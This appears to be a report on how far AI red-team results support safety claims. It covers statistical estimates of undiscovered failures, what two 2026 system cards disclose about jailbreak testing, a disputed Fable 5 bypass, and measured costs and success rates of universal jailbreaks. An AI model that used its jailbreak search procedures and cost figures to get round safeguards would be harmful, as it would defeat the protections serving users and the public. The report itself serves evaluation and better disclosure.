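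Estimates of how many failures remain undiscovered depend mainly on the rarest ones found so far. One common method squares the number of failures reported once, then divides by double the number reported twice. If a red team had 30 failures reported once and 15 reported twice, the estimate would be 30² / (2 × 15) = 30 undiscovered failures. The statistician Anne Chao designed this method to estimate a minimum, because a sample can't rule out any number of even rarer failures.

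Böhme ran a fuzzer on six programs, ten times each for 100 hours. For four of the programs, the estimated total came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. Nobody knew the real totals, so the final values were also estimates. The result therefore shows that the estimates stabilized, but not that they were accurate.

For libxml2, one of the six programs, the estimated total was about 8,900 paths after six hours and about 9,900 after 48 hours. When Böhme let the fuzzer continue for 800 hours, it found an average of 10,846, more than either estimate. On another program, discoveries seemed to have levelled off until the fuzzer found an input that opened up many new paths. Something similar could happen in a red team when a tester discovers a new kind of attack.

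In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) tested seven estimation methods. On five small programs that a fuzzer could explore completely, all but one eventually came within 15% of the right answer. The researchers then ran a fuzzer for a week on six widely used programs. The table shows the average number of basic blocks (short stretches of code) it reached.

| Program | Reached after one day | Highest of seven estimates of the total after one day | Reached after one week |
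|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,056 |

By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found more than even the highest estimate made after one day on five of the six programs. For gif2png and jsoncpp, the one-day estimates from all seven methods had implied that nothing was left to find. Liyanage and colleagues also looked at week-long tests of 32 programs and could identify a clear limit to the discoveries for only one program.

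More recently, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) warned in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* that existing methods can be unstable and often give totals that are too high rather than too low. They also found that models that matched the pattern of discoveries more closely did not give better estimates.

Human testers make estimation harder still because they learn from each attempt. Lee and Böhme note that the ordinary Good-Turing estimate is too low when a fuzzer adapts its search to what it has already found. Earlier researchers tried counting only the tests since the fuzzer's last useful discovery, but the estimate was still sometimes too low. A red team could likewise count only the reports since its last new technique, but it might then have too few to work with.

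### What zero findings allow

A red team that finds nothing can't use either method, since it has no overlap and no reports to count. It can still calculate how common findings might be. Suppose that testers work for 3,000 hours without one. If findings arrive at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of 3,000 empty hours is

e^(−3,000*r*).

At one finding per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours is e^(−3), or about 5%. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so one per 1,000 hours is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of hours gives the same figure.

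The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test result is also consistent with about 100 findings in 100,000 hours of similar attacks after release. Lowering the bound to one finding per 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours of testing. The estimated 4,720 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's prototype classifiers would give a bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours.

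These bounds rest on four assumptions, and red teaming can break all of them.

| Assumption | How red teaming breaks it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Testers learn, get tired and build attacks in stages | Short sessions reveal little about attacks that take 100 hours |
| Same skill | Some attackers are more skilled than the testers or have better tools | The rate after release could be higher, although most users are less skilled |
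| Same scope | Attackers choose their own harms, languages and methods | The bound doesn't apply to anything that testers left alone |
| Unchanged system | Developers repair faults, change filters and add tools | Hours spent on an earlier version count only in part |

A developer can satisfy the last two by testing the version it will release and limiting its conclusions to the scope. The other two are harder. If the rate were constant, it wouldn't matter who worked the 3,000 hours, but in practice it matters a great deal. If 300 people work for ten hours each and find nothing, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who could succeed in ten hours is about 1%. If ten people work for 300 hours each and find nothing, the bound on the share who could succeed in 300 hours is about 26%. The larger group provides better evidence about casual attackers but hardly any about determined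 ones.

The calculation also assumes that testers and reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the upper bound doubles to one per 500 hours.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the strength of a clean result as evidence of safety depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to produce the same result. If a dangerous model would fail 1% of tests, it would pass 500 independent tests only 0.7% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence of safety. If it would fail only one test in 100,000, it would pass all 500 tests 99.5% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence of safety. Kaur examined eight sets of AI safety tests and concluded that they were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

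### First uses with AI systems

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied capture-recapture or Good-Turing to the findings of a human red team, though some researchers have used these methods on related problems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to gaps in the records of AI agents, using synthetic data. It also cites a project that used the method to judge how complete security audits of web applications were. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing to situations that a machine-learning system will encounter in use but that are rare or absent in its data.

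The study closest to red teaming, by Li and colleagues, addresses a mistake that developers could easily make. A developer who recalculates the Good-Turing estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Li and colleagues devised an upper bound on the chance of a new failure that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method works like a series of bets that this chance has fallen below some threshold. The bettor loses money when a test finds a new kind of failure and wins some when it doesn't, and the developer can stop testing once the winnings are large enough.

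They tested the bound on about 5,000 sessions in which real users worked with AI coding agents. An AI judge identified the failures, and software grouped them into 538 kinds. The bound held from start to finish in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated rounds of testing, slightly more than the guaranteed 95%. But it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than one session in ten would contain a new kind of failure.

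This method suits ordinary coding sessions better than attacks because it requires test tasks that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. A developer can sample past requests from its users, but it has no comparable sample of the attacks that people will try next year. Li and colleagues also point out that their bound treats all failures alike, so it can't rule out a failure that is both extremely rare and extremely harmful.

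### Showing that testing is unfinished

These methods are better at showing that testing is unfinished than that it is complete. If several testers worked independently, their reports were grouped by a sensible rule, and many failures were still found by only one tester, there are almost certainly more to find. The estimate of how many may be wrong, and it may be too high if testers specialised or reviewers split reports too finely. But some unnecessary testing is less harmful than releasing a model with serious faults, which could happen if the estimate is too low.

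A low estimate is much weaker evidence because it can arise by accident in so many ways. The testers may have similar backgrounds, copy each other or stop just before someone discovers a new technique. Reviewers may also group reports too broadly.

Organisers can check an estimate by continuing to test. If Good-Turing gives a 15% chance that the next report will describe a new failure, the next 50 reports should contain about seven new failures. If they contain 20, the estimate was too low. When the estimate is close to zero, inviting testers with different languages, skills or methods would be a more useful check. If most of their first ten reports are new, the low estimate applied only to failures the original testers could find.

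## What do system cards say about their red teams?

Outsiders can apply these methods only if a developer publishes enough about its testing, including how many people took part, how long they worked and what they reported. System cards are the natural place to publish this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. Both describe attempts by outside firms to jailbreak the system.

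### What two recent cards disclose

The table compares what the jailbreak sections of the two cards report about this outside testing. It leaves out Google's Gemini 4 and the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2026.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Four private firms, unnamed | Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs |
| Number of people | Not given | Not given |
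| Working time | Not given | About 74 hours at Trajectory Labs, not given for 10a Labs |
| Attempts | Not given | Over 6,500 requests at Trajectory Labs, over 6,700 prompts at 10a Labs |
| Human or automated | Both, shares not given | Both at 10a Labs, shares not given; much manual work at Trajectory Labs |
| Expertise | Experience of testing OpenAI's models and safeguards | Not given |
| Instructions | Find jailbreaks that unlock blocked behaviour and leave the model capable | Trajectory Labs: reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws; 10a Labs: cyber tasks, no details |
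| Access | Test interface with feedback on what each stage of the safeguards blocked | Isolated test tasks at Trajectory Labs, otherwise not given |
| Version tested | Not given | Final version, by the card's general rule |
| Reason for stopping | Not given | Not given |
| Findings by severity | None that met OpenAI's criteria, lesser findings not given | No universal jailbreak; 11 possible jailbreaks, without severity ratings |

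Neither card says how many people took part, so the number of testers supplied by OpenAI's four firms is unknown. Neither card explains why testing ended, which affects how to interpret a failure to find problems. Testers might have run out of ideas, reached the end of a contract or stopped because the release date had arrived. Elsewhere in the Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that limited time reduced the depth of its analysis of how well people could monitor the model's reasoning.

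The most useful figure in the table is the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1. The firm found no universal jailbreaks in that time, but if they turned up at a constant rate, this result would be consistent with a rate as high as one every 25 hours. One tester in Anthropic's earlier bounty needed 100 hours for a single successful attack, although on a different system and subject. Trajectory Labs sent a request every 41 seconds on average, so software probably sent many of them.

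Unlike ordinary users, OpenAI's testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. This makes their lack of findings more impressive than the same result from people with ordinary accounts. But without the hours spent or the number of attempts, readers can't tell how thorough the search was.

### Who decides what counts

Anthropic says it reviewed the transcripts of the 11 possible jailbreaks that Trajectory Labs reported and decided that, in every case, Fable 5.1 had given only help that company policy allows. In one case, the model had found and repaired a software flaw. Six of the other ten sessions produced no working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). In the remaining four, the testers did obtain an exploit, but a second, less capable AI model supplied the most important steps.

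Another reviewer might have counted those four sessions as findings, because the testers set out to produce an exploit and succeeded. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little danger, but the card doesn't present this as a test result. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing enough detail for readers to disagree with its decision.

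OpenAI publishes the criteria its reviewers use to judge jailbreaks. The reviewers first check whether an attack unlocks behaviour that company policy forbids. If it does, they measure how much the attack weakens the model's abilities, since a jailbreak is less useful if it leaves the model confused. For cyberattacks, they measure this with a set of hacking tasks. The four firms found no jailbreak that met the criteria. OpenAI does not publish the cases that fell short, and the card does not say how many came close, so the firms may have found dozens of lesser jailbreaks or none.

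### Automated testing gets more space

OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. This counts only the computing needed to run Astra, not the AI attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported over 700,000 hours. The lower figure for Astra does not show that testing shrank, because it covers only part of the work and OpenAI describes its newer attackers as more efficient. OpenAI gives no comparable estimate of the hours people spent attacking Astra.

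The automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. The automated attackers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders can't see. The card does not say whether these jailbreaks would have met the criteria for the outside firms' findings. If they would have, the firms may have missed them because they lacked the same access, or OpenAI may have blocked them before the firms started.

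One automated comparison of Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, used a fixed set of attacks involving high-risk biology. AI attackers had written these prompts to defeat earlier models, so the older model was bound to do badly. Astra refused to give unsafe help 97.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score is still informative, because half the prompts came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The test covered the model without the filters that customers also face.

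Developers can reuse attacks from earlier competitions in automated tests. OpenAI reports results on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions that tried to hijack a model through text it read while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show how well Astra resists attacks that people have already tried on other models, but not what the competitors would find if they could study Astra and adapt.

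SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards with another fixed set of requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered the rest, about one in six, though SecureBio had noted when testing GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary in how dangerous they are.

Anthropic reports automated results separately. In tests with its AI attacker, which could make up to 400 calls to the model per task, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5. Gray Swan ran another AI attacker on 24 scenarios containing known software flaws and obtained no working exploits. In a separate test, the attacker got useful information from only two of 200 questions.

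### From testing to a claim of safety

The cards and launch announcements contain several kinds of claim, which need different amounts of evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| What testers did | Trajectory Labs spent "roughly 74 hours" on Fable 5.1 | The records |
| What nobody found | "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" (Fable 5.1) | The records, the search and the definition of "critical" |
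| What nobody found | "No jailbreaks that met these criteria" (Astra) | The records, the search and OpenAI's criteria |
| Whether the safeguards suffice | "sufficient for Astra's public launch" | All of the above, plus judgements about other safeguards, possible harm and acceptable risk |
| Whether the safeguards suffice | "robust enough for a general release" (Fable 5) | The same |

OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, relying on an unpublished report and the recommendation of an internal safety group. The red team's results may have contributed to that decision but could not have settled it, because someone could accept every fact in the card and still think the remaining risk too high.

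"Critical" in the Fable 5.1 claim is the highest of five levels on a draft scale that Anthropic published in summer 2026 for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks. The lower levels are informational, low, medium and high, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily attackers could learn about it.

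The claim about Fable 5.1 therefore doesn't rule out a high-severity jailbreak, one level below critical. It also doesn't cover biological weapons or any other harm outside cybersecurity. The card separately reports that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak. That statement is stronger in one respect, but it covers only the firm's 74 hours of testing.

A jailbreak technique gets zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. A paid red team's best discoveries will therefore tend to rate lower than the same techniques would if someone posted them online. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, because fewer people can use a secret technique, but it makes the final rating a poor measure of how well the safeguards held up against testers. Anthropic can raise a rating that seems to understate the danger, but can't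 lower one.

A jailbreak's rating can also change when other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI explains that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It added this explanation six days after publication, in the section on whether the model follows its developer's intentions. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. In the section on jailbreaks, OpenAI does accept that some universal ones probably exist for any model of this type, and says it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

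### How OpenAI chooses outside testers

Ahmad and colleagues write that in external red teaming, OpenAI works with experts in particular fields to assess a model's capabilities and risks. The company first considers which harms matter most for a new model, then looks for people with the relevant knowledge. It also decides whether they need an early version, which can reveal the model's capabilities, or one with safeguards, which shows whether those safeguards work.

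System cards list several limits of red teaming. The results describe a model at one moment and can become outdated as the model or its uses change. Red teaming is expensive, can distress testers and produces information that could help attackers. As models become more capable, testers also need greater expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

For Astra's jailbreak testing, OpenAI chose firms that had worked on several of its earlier releases. These testers already knew its policies, safeguards and standards of proof, so they could spend more time attacking. But they may keep missing the same weaknesses, and OpenAI may also have trained Astra to resist the kinds of attack these firms had reported before.

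Subject experts had a separate role. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, including virologists, to better understand how someone might misuse future models. The experts helped decide which abilities to test and which safeguards to consider. The card doesn't say whether any of them attacked Astra.

### Claude Fable 5, before and after release

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Outsiders scrutinized the company's claims about Fable 5 that same month.

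According to SC Media, participants in an earlier bug bounty on the safeguards made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that outside red teams had not found a universal jailbreak for long tasks either, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The institute's partial success suggests that skilled attackers with more time might do better than the bounty's participants.

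Shortly after the release, an attacker known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the restrictions, citing screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the screenshots did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may have produced some of the answers.

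Anthropic also distinguished the model's own refusals from the separate classifiers that block the most dangerous content. Getting past the refusals does not disable the classifiers. A review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content. SecurityWeek reports both accounts but no independent test of the answers, so the screenshots are weak evidence for or against the safeguards.

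A different report had much greater consequences. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. After the US government learned of the report, it placed both models under export controls on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models but could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

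The two sides disagree about what happened that day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source says the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and didn't provide details of the threat. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes both Sacks and Anthropic, which called the dispute a misunderstanding.

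### What Anthropic confirmed and changed

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed the Amazon researchers' bypass but argued that it was minor. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

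These tests support Anthropic's view that the published example gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what the bypass might have achieved on problems that only Fable 5 could solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the technique and the full results.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting further jailbreaks.

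After this episode, Anthropic began developing its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also promised selected government bodies earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes this as an attempt to settle security concerns in advance and avoid more delays.

Anthropic had said before the release that its safeguards could be broken, and its bounty had already turned up two narrow jailbreaks, so the Amazon report did not disprove the company's claims. The dispute was mainly about severity, which had no agreed measure. Anthropic's later scale gives its lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other tools can do. The Amazon finding might well have received that rating, but it led the government to restrict the model within days.

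In this case, people outside the company needed more information than "no universal jailbreak." Officials needed to know what a narrow jailbreak could unlock and who could use it. If the card had described the severity of the two jailbreaks from the bounty, officials could have compared them with the new report.

### Why developers say little

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. For example, publishing a working jailbreak before a fix is ready would be dangerous. OpenAI says its published account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report that contains information attackers might use. It also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological misuse private, but has shown them to selected outside experts.

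That reason does not explain most of the gaps in the table. A criminal would learn very little from the number of testers, their general expertise or the reason they stopped. Testing hours are slightly more sensitive, since they give some idea of how much effort an attack might take. But Anthropic published them for one of its testing firms, and OpenAI publishes the computing time for its automated attacks.

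Privacy is a good reason to leave out testers' names. Someone who spends months trying to get weapons advice from a chatbot may not want strangers to know, and a firm may have promised its staff confidentiality. Totals for a whole team would rarely identify anyone. But in a team of three, "one virologist with experience of a particular pathogen" might identify someone, so the developer would have to describe expertise more broadly.

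Developers also argue that red teaming tests only part of a larger system. For Astra, OpenAI combines the model's trained refusals with classifiers and later checks for misuse, and can suspend accounts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore expect a successful jailbreak to meet further obstacles in practice.

When a developer relies on several defences, not every jailbreak is a disaster, but more disclosure is necessary because readers need to know which defences the red team faced. For example, testers with a special interface and permission to attack may never risk losing their accounts. Their results would then provide no evidence that account bans stop anyone.

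Some of the missing detail may be available to OpenAI's selected experts and Anthropic's government partners, who can examine sensitive material but can't publish it. This protects the methods, but everyone else must trust that these reviewers had enough time and access, and that each company listened to them.

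## What would a red team have to show to support a coverage claim?

Outsiders have to take less on trust if a developer claims only what its testing can support. A red team's results can contribute to four kinds of claim, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Where a red team alone stops |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: these failures exist | An accepted finding for each failure, and the version of the system | Nowhere, since its findings are enough |
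| Search: testers like these, in this time, found no others | Records of all attempts, the testers' experience and hours, the scope, and the rule for accepting a finding | Nowhere, if the organisers publish the records |
| Effort: attackers of a stated kind would need at least this much time or money | All of the above, how long successes took, and reasons to think the testers were at least as able, motivated and well equipped as the attackers | It can't establish who the attackers are or what they can do |
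| Safety: the system is safe in this area | All of the above, plus how many people will attack, how long they will persist, how much harm they could do and how much risk is acceptable | It can't estimate most of these or decide what risk to accept |

The safety claim is a coverage claim because it is based on the idea that a lack of serious findings is a sign of safety. A search claim only describes what happened, but readers can easily mistake it for a coverage claim if the developer doesn't say how limited the search was.

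A developer can sometimes support a safety claim without a red team. If a model can't help with a biological attack even when it has no safeguards, jailbreaking it achieves little. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as an argument from inability. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough, and red-team results become much more important.

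### Rewriting one sentence

"Extensive expert red teaming found no universal jailbreak" is a search claim that leaves out the search. A fuller version might read as follows, with all details invented:

> From 3 August until the contract ended on 28 August, 12 testers spent 640 hours attacking the release version of our model, with its filters on and account bans off. All had at least two years' experience of attacking language models, and none had training in biology. Nobody worked more than 90 hours. They tried, in English, to get answers to 20 questions about biological weapons. We counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it produced at least 15 answers that two biologists judged useful. The best attack produced seven.

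| Original wording | What the new version adds | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Extensive" | 12 people, 640 hours, at most 90 hours each | Attacks that take one person 100 hours to build |
| "Expert" | Attack skill but no biology | Dangerous requests that only a biologist would think of |
| "Red teaming" | Filters on, bans off, English only | Other languages, and any protection that bans provide |
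| "No universal jailbreak" | Seven answers out of 20, with a threshold of 15 | Narrower jailbreaks, and other harms such as cyberattacks |
| No mention of the version | The release version | Any later version |

The 100-hour attack is a realistic concern, since one tester in Anthropic's bounty needed that long. The seven answers are perhaps the most important addition, because the original sentence is accurate but readers wouldn't guess from it that one attack had obtained more than a third of the answers.

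The developer could also rate how serious that attack was. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale in November 2026 that grades jailbreaks by the abilities they unlock, their scope and how easily people could use them.

### Claims about effort and cost

Developers would struggle to show that no jailbreak exists. Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute's red team broke the safeguards of every system it tested. But the effort required varied greatly, and models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A claim about how much effort it takes to break a system is therefore more believable than a claim that nobody can break it, and more useful for comparing systems.

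Effort can mean hours, attempts or money. Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt will succeed. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 99.7% chance against Gemini. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may never work, so these estimates are rough. Even so, a low success rate per attempt may offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

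FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison measured effort in money. Timm and colleagues report that random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278 each, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken in the comparison.

Each combination of jailbreak components had to pass three rounds to count as a break. Timm and colleagues first tried it on eight requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it succeeded on at least four requests in a field, they tried 24 more, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried the full set of 72. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to the full set. With 1,500 combinations, the first round alone required 60,000 tests per model.

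An AI judge decided which replies counted as successes. It missed 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only 67% and fall below the threshold. The judge can't have been this strict with every attack, because ten biology jailbreaks did pass on the older Grok 4.3, but the absence of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is still weaker evidence than it appears. Missed successes probably don't explain the good results for Claude and GPT, because reviewers who checked 200 replies from earlier versions of those models found no successful attacks.

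The estimate that a jailbreak for Claude or GPT would cost over $14,000 is a statistical lower bound rather than a measured price. It is similar to the upper bound a red team can put on its rate of findings after many hours without a finding. The cost bound applies only to someone who searches the same set of combinations as FAR.AI with the same tools. All four models have the same bound in biology, so the test found no difference between them there.

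The prices also depend on how the attacker works. Finding a chemical weapons jailbreak for Gemini would cost an estimated $307 if the attacker quickly discarded weak combinations, but $3,300 if they tested every combination in full. For cyberattacks on Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24, while the technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who has to find and confirm one jailbreak. The lower figure is apparently total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The models ranked in the same order when Timm and colleagues changed their assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

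Timm and colleagues tested the models under nearly identical conditions. They tested Gemini two weeks before the others and set a lower limit on the length of its replies, but the limit cut off fewer than 0.1% of them. A more important limitation is that one experienced red-teamer chose all 500 expert-guided combinations, and another expert might have chosen better ones. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

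AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The jailbreak is consistent with FAR.AI's result, which covered only one method of attack, but not with a broader claim that the model was secure.

### How a safety case turns effort into risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. It concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The argument has six main steps:

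1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after each hour of work.
3. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans, then extends the results to estimate what longer efforts would achieve.
4. Specialists estimate how long novices would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time with an unprotected model.
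5. The developer adds the time needed to get past the safeguards, and calculates how much harm to expect.
6. The developer subtracts the harm to expect if the assistant did not exist.

The expected harm per year is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average harm from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who persists for time *t* will succeed. Safeguards reduce *p*(*t*) by slowing attackers. If an attack would take 30 days with an unprotected model and the safeguards add 60, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success.

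In the following invented example, novices attempt 20 attacks a year. With an unprotected model, they need 30 days to reach a 5% chance of success, and anyone who stops sooner fails. Without any AI, there would be 0.02 successful attacks a year. The developer is willing to accept at most 0.05 additional successful attacks a year.

| Delay from safeguards | Novices who persist long enough | Successful attacks per year | Added by the AI |
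|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 60 days, as the red team's results suggest | 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 30 days, if real attackers are twice as fast | 15% | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The developer would release the model based on the red team's figures, but if real attackers were twice as fast as the testers, the added risk would be more than double the limit. Step 5 therefore depends on how testers compare with attackers. Clymer and colleagues require only that testers be more competent than novices on average, and at least as motivated and well equipped.

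To support this, the imaginary developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards and pays them large rewards for success. Testers own no shares in the company, so they don't profit from an early release. They can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also recommends giving testers advantages, such as weaker filters or full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might work much harder than they do.

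Comparing averages misses the risk that one skilled person could publish a jailbreak that thousands of novices copy. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, and fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak became available. This delay depends on the harm taking weeks of repeated requests, so the argument works poorly if an attacker needs only a few answers or can act within days.

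The rewritten claim in the safety case also accounts for the lack of account bans during testing. Instead of closing testers' accounts, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their results. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to estimate how many people will attack and how long they will persist, and a red team can't check those estimates. The method may be most useful for making each assumption visible, so a critic can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

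### Proposals for better reporting

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step plan, which Clymer and colleagues followed. The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, tests them, plans further tests after release, and says whether the evidence is sufficient and why. Because the requirement comes first, the developer can't easily lower it after a disappointing test.

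McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, concentrate on what the developer publishes. They consulted 23 experts and produced a checklist of 28 items for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The checklist covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, rather than red teaming. Many items would still improve a red-team report:

- the exact version tested, and which safeguards were active
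- how often graders agreed with each other
- which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether it chose them in advance
- how long staff had to study the results before release
- any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

A version of McCaslin and colleagues' checklist for red teaming would also need items on the testers' experience, their hours, the scope and the reason for stopping. McCaslin and colleagues sensibly suggest handling secrecy by having the developer give sensitive details to an independent body, which then publishes a statement in the system card. However, their checklist measures how well a test is reported, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

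Sinha and colleagues draw on network security, where red teams and their clients agree on rules of engagement before testing starts. The rules set out the scope, the attackers to imitate, the permitted methods and the deadlines for publication. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported this preparatory stage. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions that could help organisers plan it.

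Sinha and colleagues also want developers to protect good-faith testers from legal action and let them publish vulnerabilities after a grace period. The right to publish is especially valuable because a developer that controls the system card could otherwise leave out an embarrassing finding. Publication can also warn other companies. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had the same one.

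These proposals complement each other. Rules of engagement would set the terms before testing, a checklist like STREAM would make the results easier to judge, and the institute's principles would connect those results to the release decision.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The summaries must include the results and how much outside evaluators took part, but developers can withhold details to protect security or trade secrets. The act does not specifically require them to publish the number of testers or the hours worked. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a seriously inflated coverage claim could in principle break the law.

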